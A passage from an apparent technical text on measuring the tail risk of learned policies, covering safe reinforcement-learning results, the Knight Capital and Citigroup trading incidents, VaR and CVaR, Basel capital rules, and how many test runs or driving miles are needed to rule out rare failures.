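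In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the resulting tails. They trained policies with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards. Each type of violation adds 1 to the cost of a step, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25 per run. They then ran each trained policy 100 times, with a new layout each time, and averaged the costs of the ten worst runs. Each row of the table averages the results of one to four trained policies. Return is the total reward in a run.

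| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
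| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Costs in the worst tenth of runs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. But in eight of the nine rows the average cost also exceeds the budget, so an assessor would have rejected those policies without looking at the tail. Only CPO on PointGoal1 has a good average that hides a bad tail. Its average cost was 19, and the worst tenth of runs caused nearly three quarters of it. CPO also achieved little, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. The 19 is an average over three trained policies, so one of them may still have exceeded the budget on average.

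A later experiment in the same paper produced two more cases, both on the PointPush1 task. The two policies had average costs of 8 and 20, but their worst-tenth costs were 76 and 204. Their returns were about zero.

### Where stricter limits worked

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation:

- switching from seeking reward to avoiding violations wherever a learned model predicts danger
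- telling the policy how much of its cost budget is left
- setting the penalty according to the worst recent runs
- predicting the whole distribution of future costs for each action

None of them worked in 38 training attempts. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. The robots had largely stopped doing the task, and their worst runs still far exceeded the cost limit.

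The results were much better for locomotion, where simulated robots run or hop and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming adapted a method that penalizes the predicted tail of costs, and they call it OQ-SAC. On three of four tasks, every policy it produced kept its worst-tenth cost within 25. On the fourth, four of five policies did, and the other reached 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a running task, OQ-SAC had an average return of 2,868 and zero cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a worst-tenth cost of 597.

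A variant of the new method that penalized only average cost also had safe tails on the two tasks where it was tested. So did SAC-Lagrangian, in single attempts on the same tasks, when its limit on average cost was lowered from 25 to 10 or 5. A strict enough limit on the average can therefore control the tail in some tasks.

The difference likely arises because locomotion policies often had runs that were both safe and productive. All of OQ-SAC's runs on HalfCheetah were within budget, and most had a high return. In navigation, the safe runs on PointGoal2 achieved almost nothing, and only 7% of runs on PointButton1 were both safe and productive. A robot that runs too fast can slow down and still make progress, but navigation hazards may lie where the robot has to go, in which case a penalty on cost also discourages the task.

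This explanation is uncertain because every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, and the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. To investigate, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, training one policy for each number. The worst-tenth cost was 40.9 with one hazard and 176.9 with eight, and no setting was safe. With two hazards, 94 of the 100 runs were within budget, but the worst-tenth cost was 116.2, so the other six runs must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each worst-tenth figure is based on only ten runs.

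### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital made trades that cost it more than $460 million. The fault was in its order router, a program that splits up customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that had once activated the old function. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, the old function kept sending out further orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

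In 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each trade might not have stopped it. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them.

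The incident shows that many ordinary actions can add up to an extreme one when nothing limits their total. Unlike policy B, it did not involve a tested policy making a rare bad decision. The seven updated servers processed their orders correctly, while the eighth was certain to fail once it received the new type of order. No amount of testing the new code would have found the fault, because it was in the old code, but a check of what was running on each server would have.

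### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning the system let traders override.

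Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small parts and sells them over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after entering the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

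The algorithm was carrying out the order it had received, so the incident is little evidence of whether it makes rare errors on normal orders. But it shows that an extreme input can cause a policy to take extreme actions, and an assessor would miss this risk if the test distribution contained only sensible orders. The algorithm's design also limited the damage. It sold gradually, which left time to cancel when under 1% of the $189 billion had reached the market.

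The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticizes Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following orders through all of them. It also notes that the London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of an order, although its New York counterpart did. A test that sent an absurdly large order through the whole chain could have revealed the missing limit.

### Should a risk-neutral operator care about the tail?

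A risk-neutral operator, which cares only about its average result, has good reason to choose B. Over a million decisions, B earns about 1,000,000 euros and A earns 950,000. If the losses occur independently, the chance that B ends up behind A is about two in a million. But the operator needs to know B's true average, which a short test cannot provide. The case for B also depends on the operator surviving every loss, bearing all the harm itself and being able to make up for losses later.

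Bankruptcy risk matters even to an operator that cares only about averages, because a bankrupt operator earns nothing more. Suppose the operator starts with 100 euros and closes when its money runs out. Under B, a large loss in roughly the first 800 decisions would bankrupt it, and its total chance of bankruptcy is about 8%. This reduces B's average total over a million planned decisions to about 917,000 euros, less than A's 950,000. A larger reserve solves this if losses come one at a time, but a common cause can produce many at once, as it did at Knight. The SEC found that Knight had "net capital problems" after its 45 minutes of trading, and the firm merged with another trading company the following year.

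The operator's average also leaves out any harm to other people. If each of B's large losses also costs bystanders 2,000 euros, B's average gain for everyone together is about 0.80 euros per decision, compared with 0.95 for A. Even a risk-neutral supervisor should then prefer A. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and as a result some other traders got worse prices, though others got better ones. The SEC rule that Knight broke requires brokers to protect other market participants and the financial system as well as themselves.

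Finally, later profits can make up for a trading loss, but not for an irreversible loss such as a death in a collision. An operator can try to account for this by assigning each death a very large loss when calculating the average. The average then depends almost entirely on events that a test of ordinary length is unlikely to include, which makes the sampling fault worse.

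## Which numbers describe the tail?

Policy B's average hardly reflects its rare loss of 1,000 euros, so an assessor needs other numbers to describe that loss. The four common ones are failure probability, value at risk (VaR), conditional value at risk (CVaR) and maximum loss. The choice among them can change which of two policies appears riskier.

### Four measures of the same losses

Let L be the loss from one decision or run, P a probability, and α the tail fraction. Then

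failure probability = P(L > largest acceptable loss)

VaR = the smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ α

CVaR = the average of the worst fraction α of losses

maximum loss = the smallest t for which P(L > t) = 0

A failure can also be an event, such as a collision, rather than a loss above a limit. Finance papers usually state 1 − α rather than the tail fraction α, so their "99% VaR" is the VaR at α = 1%.

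The tail fraction may not be a whole number of runs. In the list of 20 ordering runs, for example, the worst 7.5% is one and a half runs. CVaR then includes all of the largest loss and half of the next one, which gives (400 + 32) / 1.5 = 288 euros.

For policy B at a tail fraction of 1%, VaR is a gain of 1.10 euros, because only one decision in 10,000 does worse than that. The worst 1% of decisions consists of the large losses, which make up a hundredth of it, and ordinary gains, so

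CVaR = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × (−1.10) ≈ 8.9 euros

Policy A gains 0.95 on every decision, so its VaR, CVaR and maximum loss all equal a gain of 0.95. Policy B is safer by VaR, but A is safer by CVaR and maximum loss.

The choice of tail fraction matters too:

| Tail fraction | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of policy B | gain of 1.10 | gain of 1.10 | gain of 1.10 | gain of 1.10 |
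| CVaR of policy B | gain of 0.10 | loss of 8.9 | loss of 99 | loss of 1,000 |

CVaR is an average, so it can hide differences within the tail. Suppose B's large losses follow the Pareto distribution from the previous section instead of always being 1,000 euros. They still average 1,000 euros, so every CVaR in the table stays the same. CVaR differs between the two versions of B only when the tail fraction is smaller than the frequency of the large losses. At 0.001%, CVaR is 1,000 euros with the fixed loss and about 6,300 euros with the Pareto losses. An assessor who reports CVaR at several tail fractions is less likely to miss such a difference. The maximum loss also distinguishes the two versions, since the Pareto distribution has no maximum.

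The mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to write CVaR, which Besbes and Rieger use in their work on learned policies:

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + (average of max(L − t, 0)) / α ]

The expression takes a threshold t and adds the average excess over it, divided by α. For policy B, t = 0 gives 0 + 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, t = 100 gives 109, and t = −1.10 gives the minimum, 8.9. The threshold that gives the minimum is always the VaR, so one calculation yields both measures. The formula also helps in training, because a program can adjust t together with the policy without first working out which runs belong to the tail.

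### Adding risks together

In 1999 Artzner and three colleagues proposed four axioms for a sensible measure of risk. A measure that satisfies them all is called coherent:

1. Monotonicity: if one policy never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
2. Translation invariance: an extra fee of 5 euros on every run raises the risk by exactly 5 euros.
3. Positive homogeneity: if every loss doubles, the risk doubles.
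4. Subadditivity: the risk of two activities together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR and maximum loss are coherent. The plain average is also coherent, so a coherent measure can still be almost insensitive to the tail. VaR satisfies the first three axioms but can violate the fourth.

Consider two independent loans, each of which loses 100 euros with probability 4% and otherwise nothing. At a tail fraction of 5%, one loan has a VaR of 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of the two loans fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. For CVaR, the worst 5% of cases for one loan contain all the failures, which gives 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. Both loans fail in 0.16% of cases, and the remaining 4.84% of the pair's tail consists of single failures:

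CVaR of the pair = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

| Tail fraction 5% | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Sum for two loans | 0 | 160 |
| Two loans pooled | 100 | 103.2 |

This matters for a policy that makes many small decisions. If a lender required a VaR of 0 for each loan, its policy could approve 1,000 of these loans, which would lose 4,000 euros on average. The CVaR of the total loss is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, however the losses depend on each other. VaR also has this property for some distributions, including the normal distribution at the usual tail fractions, but it tends to lack it when losses are rare and large.

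### Why bank rules moved to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors from major economies, writes international standards for how much capital banks have to hold to absorb trading losses. Before the 2007–09 financial crisis, a bank that used its own risk model based this amount on VaR at a tail fraction of 1%. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), VaR did not reflect losses with a probability below 1% and so gave banks an incentive to hold positions with little risk in normal conditions and a lot in the tail. The fund that sells puts has this risk profile.

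The Basel Committee added a second VaR for stressed markets in 2009. In 2016 it replaced both VaRs with CVaR at a tail fraction of 2.5%, under the name expected shortfall. In a 2013 consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book*, the Committee explained that it chose 2.5% because the new figure would capture a broadly similar level of risk to the old one, while model results would generally be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers.

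For a normal distribution the match is close. VaR at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss, and CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34. But for the Pareto losses above, CVaR at 2.5% is about 2.4 times VaR at 1%. A bank with ordinary risks would therefore need about as much capital as before, and a bank with heavy-tailed risks would need more.

The current rules are in the chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* on capital requirements. A bank calculates expected shortfall every day, as if markets were in the worst 12 months for its current portfolio since at least 2007. Many of today's prices have no record going back that far, so the bank uses a smaller set of prices and rates that do, and scales up the result:

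expected shortfall = (smaller set, worst year) × (full set, today) / (smaller set, today)

With invented figures of 80, 50 and 40 million euros, this gives 80 × 50 / 40 = 100 million.

The rules also limit the benefit of diversification. The bank calculates expected shortfall for all its risks together and separately for each of five classes of risk, such as interest rates and shares. It then averages the combined figure and the sum of the five separate figures. If the two loans were separate classes, the result would be (103.2 + 160) / 2 = 131.6. The Committee had seen that diversification benefits estimated from past data disappeared in the crisis.

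Few conclusions about how well this works in practice are possible yet. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) covers the European Commission's decision to wait and see how the US and Britain apply the same standards. The US proposal has no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out. Two banks already under the new rules, BMO and UBS, chose the standardised approach, which relies on the supervisors' formulas instead of the bank's own model, according to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. (FRTB stands for the fundamental review of the trading book.)

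### Checking a forecast against outcomes

VaR's clear advantage over CVaR is that it is easy to check. If a bank's VaR forecasts at 1% are right, losses should exceed them on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* calls each such day an exception. A bank-wide model with up to four exceptions a year is in the green zone. Five to nine lead to a higher capital requirement, and with ten or more, the supervisor may also forbid the model. A trading desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions at 1% or more than 30 at 2.5%.

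These rules check a model's VaR forecasts, although the capital requirement depends on its expected shortfall. They also count each exception once, whatever its size, so a model with three exceptions in a year is in the green zone even if each loss was a hundred times the forecast.

One reason for this gap is a property called elicitability. A measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which the correct forecast gets the lowest average score. For the average, squared error is such a rule. For VaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression works:

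score = v + max(L − v, 0) / α

where v is the forecast and L the loss that then occurs. For the pair of loans, a forecast of 0 has an average score of 160 and the correct forecast of 100 has an average score of 103.2. A supervisor with two competing VaR models can therefore score both on the same outcomes and, given enough data, prefer the one with the lower average.

No such rule exists for CVaR alone, as the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, explain the condition it violates, and an example from Besbes and Rieger, here in euros, shows the problem. At a tail fraction of 50%, compare two actions:

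- The steady action always loses 100.
- The variable action loses 200 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing.

The variable action loses an average of 100 in the worst half of its cases, so both actions have a CVaR of 100. A mixed policy takes the steady action in a quarter of cases and the variable one in the rest. Out of 16 cases, 3 lose 200, 4 lose 100 and 9 lose nothing. The mixed policy's CVaR is the average loss in the worst eight, which is (600 + 400 + 0) / 8 = 125.

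If CVaR had a scoring rule, a forecast of 100 would have the lowest average score for each action separately. The mixture's average score is a weighted average of the two actions' average scores, so 100 would also be the best forecast for the mixture. But the mixture's CVaR is 125, so no such rule exists.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* treats this as a disadvantage of expected shortfall: *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) notes that a supervisor cannot backtest it with a scoring rule of this kind. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, offer two replies. First, elicitability matters for comparing models, whereas a test of whether one model's forecasts are correct doesn't need it. Second, a scoring rule does exist for VaR and CVaR together. Without an optional term, one of their rules becomes

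score = exp(−c) × [ v + max(L − v, 0) / α − c − 1 ]

where v is the VaR forecast and c the CVaR forecast, in any convenient unit of money. The average score is lowest when both are correct. The argument against a rule for CVaR alone fails here because the two actions have different VaRs, 100 for the steady one and 0 for the variable one, so no single pair of forecasts is right for both.

The second reply is limited because only joint estimates of the two measures can be compared this way, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out. Fissler and colleagues also acknowledge that many scoring rules would work and that the choice between them is open. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) more simply tests VaR at several tail fractions at once. This checks CVaR indirectly, because CVaR equals the average of the VaRs at all tail fractions up to α.

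Comparing models can reveal faults that testing one alone misses. Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 days of returns 10,000 times, with an expected return that changed daily. One model used each day's expected return, while a cruder one used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests tended to accept the cruder model when a bank used it, even though the better model was available. Fissler and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require a bank to show that its model beats a standard one.

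The objection to CVaR matters less before deployment, because an assessor with a simulator can run the policy many times and average the worst runs directly, without scoring forecasts. The difficulty returns once the policy is in use and the firm wants to check its CVaR forecast or choose between two forecasting methods.

### Actions and whole runs

The same measures apply to actions if L stands for the size of an action. Suppose an ordering rule normally orders 10 units, but orders 1,000 in one decision out of 10,000. At a tail fraction of 1%, the VaR of the order size is 10 units and the CVaR is 19.9. Many actions can be extreme in two directions, as when a car steers too far left or right. L can then be the distance from a reference action, such as the action a simple rule would have chosen. Failure probability still works for actions that have no meaningful size, such as a language-model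 agent deleting a customer's file.

An assessor also has to decide whether L is the loss of one step or of a whole run, because the tail of a run depends on how losses cluster. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 decisions by policy B. In one case the large losses occur independently. In the other they all come together, so that one run in 10,000 loses 1,000 euros at every step and the other runs have no large losses. Single steps have the same distribution in both cases, and the average gain per run is about 1,000 euros in both. At a tail fraction of 1%, the other figures are:

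| | 1,000 single-step figures added up | Whole run, independent losses | Whole run, losses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | gain of 1,100 | gain of 99 | gain of 1,100 |
| CVaR | loss of 8,911 | loss of 385 | loss of 8,911 |

Testing single steps can't show whether a run's CVaR is 385 or 8,911. Because CVaR is subadditive, the sum of the single-step CVaRs is an upper limit on the run's CVaR. VaR has no such guarantee, and in the run with independent losses it is higher than the sum of the single-step VaRs.

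The upper limit holds only if the single-step figures come from situations the policy reaches during a run. If an assessor starts every step from a fresh, ordinary situation, the test leaves out the states that earlier errors lead to, so the fishery policy would pass it.

A run also has to be long enough for the harm to show. For this, the Basel Committee estimates how long a bank would need to get out of a position in a stressed market without moving prices much. It sets this time at 10 days for the share prices of large companies and up to 120 days for some credit risks. A one-day run of a trading policy could miss most of the loss on a position that takes months to sell.

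### One trained version or the whole training procedure?

So far, L has varied only because the situations and outcomes vary. Besbes and Rieger pool the losses of many trained versions of the policy, as in the earlier example of ten ordering rules, so that L also reflects chance differences in the training sample and any randomness in the policy.

Their regret is the gap between the pooled CVaR and that of the ideal policy, which knows the true distribution. It has two parts:

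post-sample regret = average CVaR of the separate versions − CVaR of the ideal policy

sample-risk premium = pooled CVaR − average CVaR of the separate versions

Post-sample regret measures how much worse the learned actions are than the best one. The premium measures the tail risk that an assessor misses by testing versions separately and averaging the results. Neither can be negative. For the premium, this follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula: pooling requires one threshold t for all versions, and letting each version use its own best threshold can't raise the average.

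The steady and variable actions show that the premium can account for all of the regret. Suppose the training procedure chooses the steady action if the variable action would have lost 200 in the first past observation, and the variable action otherwise. A quarter of the trained versions then choose the steady action. Every version has a CVaR of 100, which is the best possible, so the post-sample regret is zero and an assessor who tested any one version would find nothing to improve. The pooled CVaR is 125, as calculated above, so the premium is 25.

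Besbes and Rieger also calculate both parts for a shop deciding how much to order. In their example, scaled up here, demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 units, a unit costs 0.50 euros and sells for 1 euro, and unsold units are worthless. With a tail fraction of 10%, the ideal order is 50 units, which gains an average of 12.50 euros in the worst tenth of cases. The learned policy chooses the order that would have had the lowest CVaR on past demand.

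| Past observations | Post-sample regret (euros) | Sample-risk premium (euros) | Premium's share of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.32 | 7.45 | 76% |
| 430 | 0.57 | 4.64 | 89% |
| 1,630 | 0.15 | 2.58 | 95% |
| 6,430 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 97% |

Quadrupling the data cuts the post-sample regret to about a quarter but the premium only to about half, so the premium's share of the total grows. In other examples, where the loss was the squared distance between the action and the outcome, the premium's share was between 74% and 94%.

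These shares measure the gap to the ideal policy, not the total tail risk, and 97% of a small gap may not matter much. Disasters don't account for most of the premium in the shop example, because some versions order very little and the pooled tail includes many ordinary days on which they earn a few euros instead of 25. The analysis covers a single decision with one number to choose and assumes a fresh, independent sample for each version. Real retraining often reuses data, as Alibaba's does, so the same unrepresentative data may skew successive versions. Besbes and Rieger give no comparable figures for neural networks that act over many steps.

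An assessor should judge either one version or the training procedure, depending on what the firm wants permission to do. If the firm will deploy one fixed version, the assessor should use that version's CVaR, because the result of training is already fixed. If the firm will retrain every six weeks without fully testing each new version, the assessor has to judge the procedure, because most of the versions the firm will use do not exist yet. The assessor also has to judge the procedure when a retailer trains a separate rule for each of thousands of products and cannot examine them all.

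A full test before each release reduces this problem, because the firm can reject a version trained on an unlucky sample. Such a test would catch the unlucky version among the ten ordering rules, but it would not remove the premium in the steady-and-variable example, where every version passes. A firm that wants a figure for the procedure should pool the losses of only the versions that pass its tests, since those are the ones it would deploy.

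The table compares the measures, with figures for policy B at a tail fraction of 1% where they apply. Failure here means a loss above 500 euros.

| Measure | Policy B | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01% | How often unacceptable outcomes occur | How far losses exceed the limit, and near misses |
| VaR | gain of 1.10 | The loss that at most 1% of cases exceed | The size of losses beyond it, and some risks that emerge only when activities combine |
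| CVaR of one version | loss of 8.9 | The average severity of the worst 1% | Differences within the tail, and luck in training |
| CVaR pooled over versions | 8.9 if retraining changes nothing | Tail risk from training and outcomes together | Which version caused the losses |
| Maximum loss | 1,000 | The worst possible case, if there is one | How likely it is; the largest loss in a test may be far smaller |

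## How many test runs would rule out a rare failure?

Policy B loses 1,000 euros in one decision out of 10,000, and a test of 1,000 decisions misses it nine times out of ten. A test without failures can't rule out such a loss, but it does put an easily calculated upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of runs, and an assessor tries it in n independent runs. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. By convention, an assessor rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

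(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

95% upper limit on the failure probability ≈ 3 / n

To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. At 99% confidence, these numbers rise to about 46,000 and 4.6 million.

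The 95% means that a policy whose failure rate is above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular policy's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

If the test contains k failures, the assessor looks for the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this exact calculation as the standard against which they compare a newer method. A single failure raises the limit by more than half:

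| Failures in the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit after 30,000 runs (per 10,000) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Runs needed to rule out one in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 105,000 | 170,000 |

The better aircraft warning system in *Policy Validation* had 3 collisions in 10,000 runs. The upper limit on its true collision rate is 7.8 per 10,000, more than twice the measured rate.

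An assessor should fix the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before testing. After seeing one failure in 30,000 runs, an assessor may be tempted to add 17,000 more and pass the policy if none of them fails. Allowing this raises the chance of passing a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

A test that allows no failures needs relatively few runs but rejects many good policies. A policy with half the permitted failure rate, one in 20,000, gets through 30,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. With 194,000 runs and up to 12 failures allowed, it would pass 82% of the time, and a policy at the permitted rate would still pass only 5% of the time.

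### Life-critical software

These numbers are manageable for a fast simulator, but some requirements are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, a typical target for flight control. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. The zero-failure bound requires three times as much testing.

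The target is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting a similar requirement, one failure in a billion hours, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how reliability improves as developers find and repair faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If it kept falling at that rate, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair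 can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so testers have to restart the count of failure-free runs after each repair.

Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem from the side of belief. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model of ignorance,

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

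After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. For example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe in the million before testing starts.

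According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs per second. If a system receives only one input a day, and each takes 0.1 seconds to test, the same target needs 1.3 years of testing. An ordering policy that decides every few days is closer to this case. If a simulator needs 0.1 seconds for a 90-day run, one processor completes 3 million runs in three and a half days. If each run of a language-model agent cost one euro, 3 million runs would cost 3 million euros, and someone would still have to check what the agent did.

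### Driving miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how many test miles it would take to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

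Measuring the rate takes longer. The relative margin of error of a count x is about 1.96 / √x, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet is better, Kalra and Paddock use

miles = λ × [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ) ]²

where H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The two constants set 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the difference. For a fleet that is 20% safer, the answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. More common events need far fewer miles:

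| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Part of this table is no longer hypothetical, because the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. From its figures, this works out to 3 such crashes instead of about 58. With 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark is 21, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. An independent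 study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% below the human rate.

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes on their own. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore narrowly fail to rule out that rate, and one death would raise the upper limit to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

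In June, Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet adds roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. A bigger improvement would take much less time to demonstrate. A record of 580 million miles with no more than two deaths would be enough to show that the fleet's death rate is below Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the true rate were 80% below that figure, the fleet would have an 87% chance of achieving this record, around the end of 2027.

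The miles support conclusions only about the conditions and software under which they were driven. Waymo's five service areas get almost no snow, so the miles can't show how safely its cars drive in it. The total also combines many software releases, so it can't establish that the newest one is as safe as the rest. Waymo accumulated these miles after deployment, and it judges each new release beforehand through a separate safety case, a structured argument with its own tests. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS points out, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

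### Counting what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock reason as if mileage were the only evidence of a car's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, which already justify some confidence in it. The message proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to that confidence.

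One way to calculate this is conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed after their 1993 paper. The assessor uses evidence from before the test to state a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The assessor doesn't have to specify any other beliefs, because the method uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

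For a clean test, the least favourable beliefs place θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above the limit p₀ that the policy has to meet, where a bad policy has its best chance of going undetected. Bayes' rule then gives

odds that the policy meets the limit ≈ θ / (1 − θ) × exp(n × (p₀ − ε))

Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 runs and the goal is one in 100,000. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1.

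| Confidence in the goal before the test | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs needed | 8,300 | 33,000 | 57,000 |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs just over a quarter of the 30,000 runs. In the driving example, 90% confidence that the cars are ten times safer than people would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 76 million. But an assessor with only 50% confidence needs slightly more runs than the zero-failure bound, because the method assumes the worst about the other 50%.

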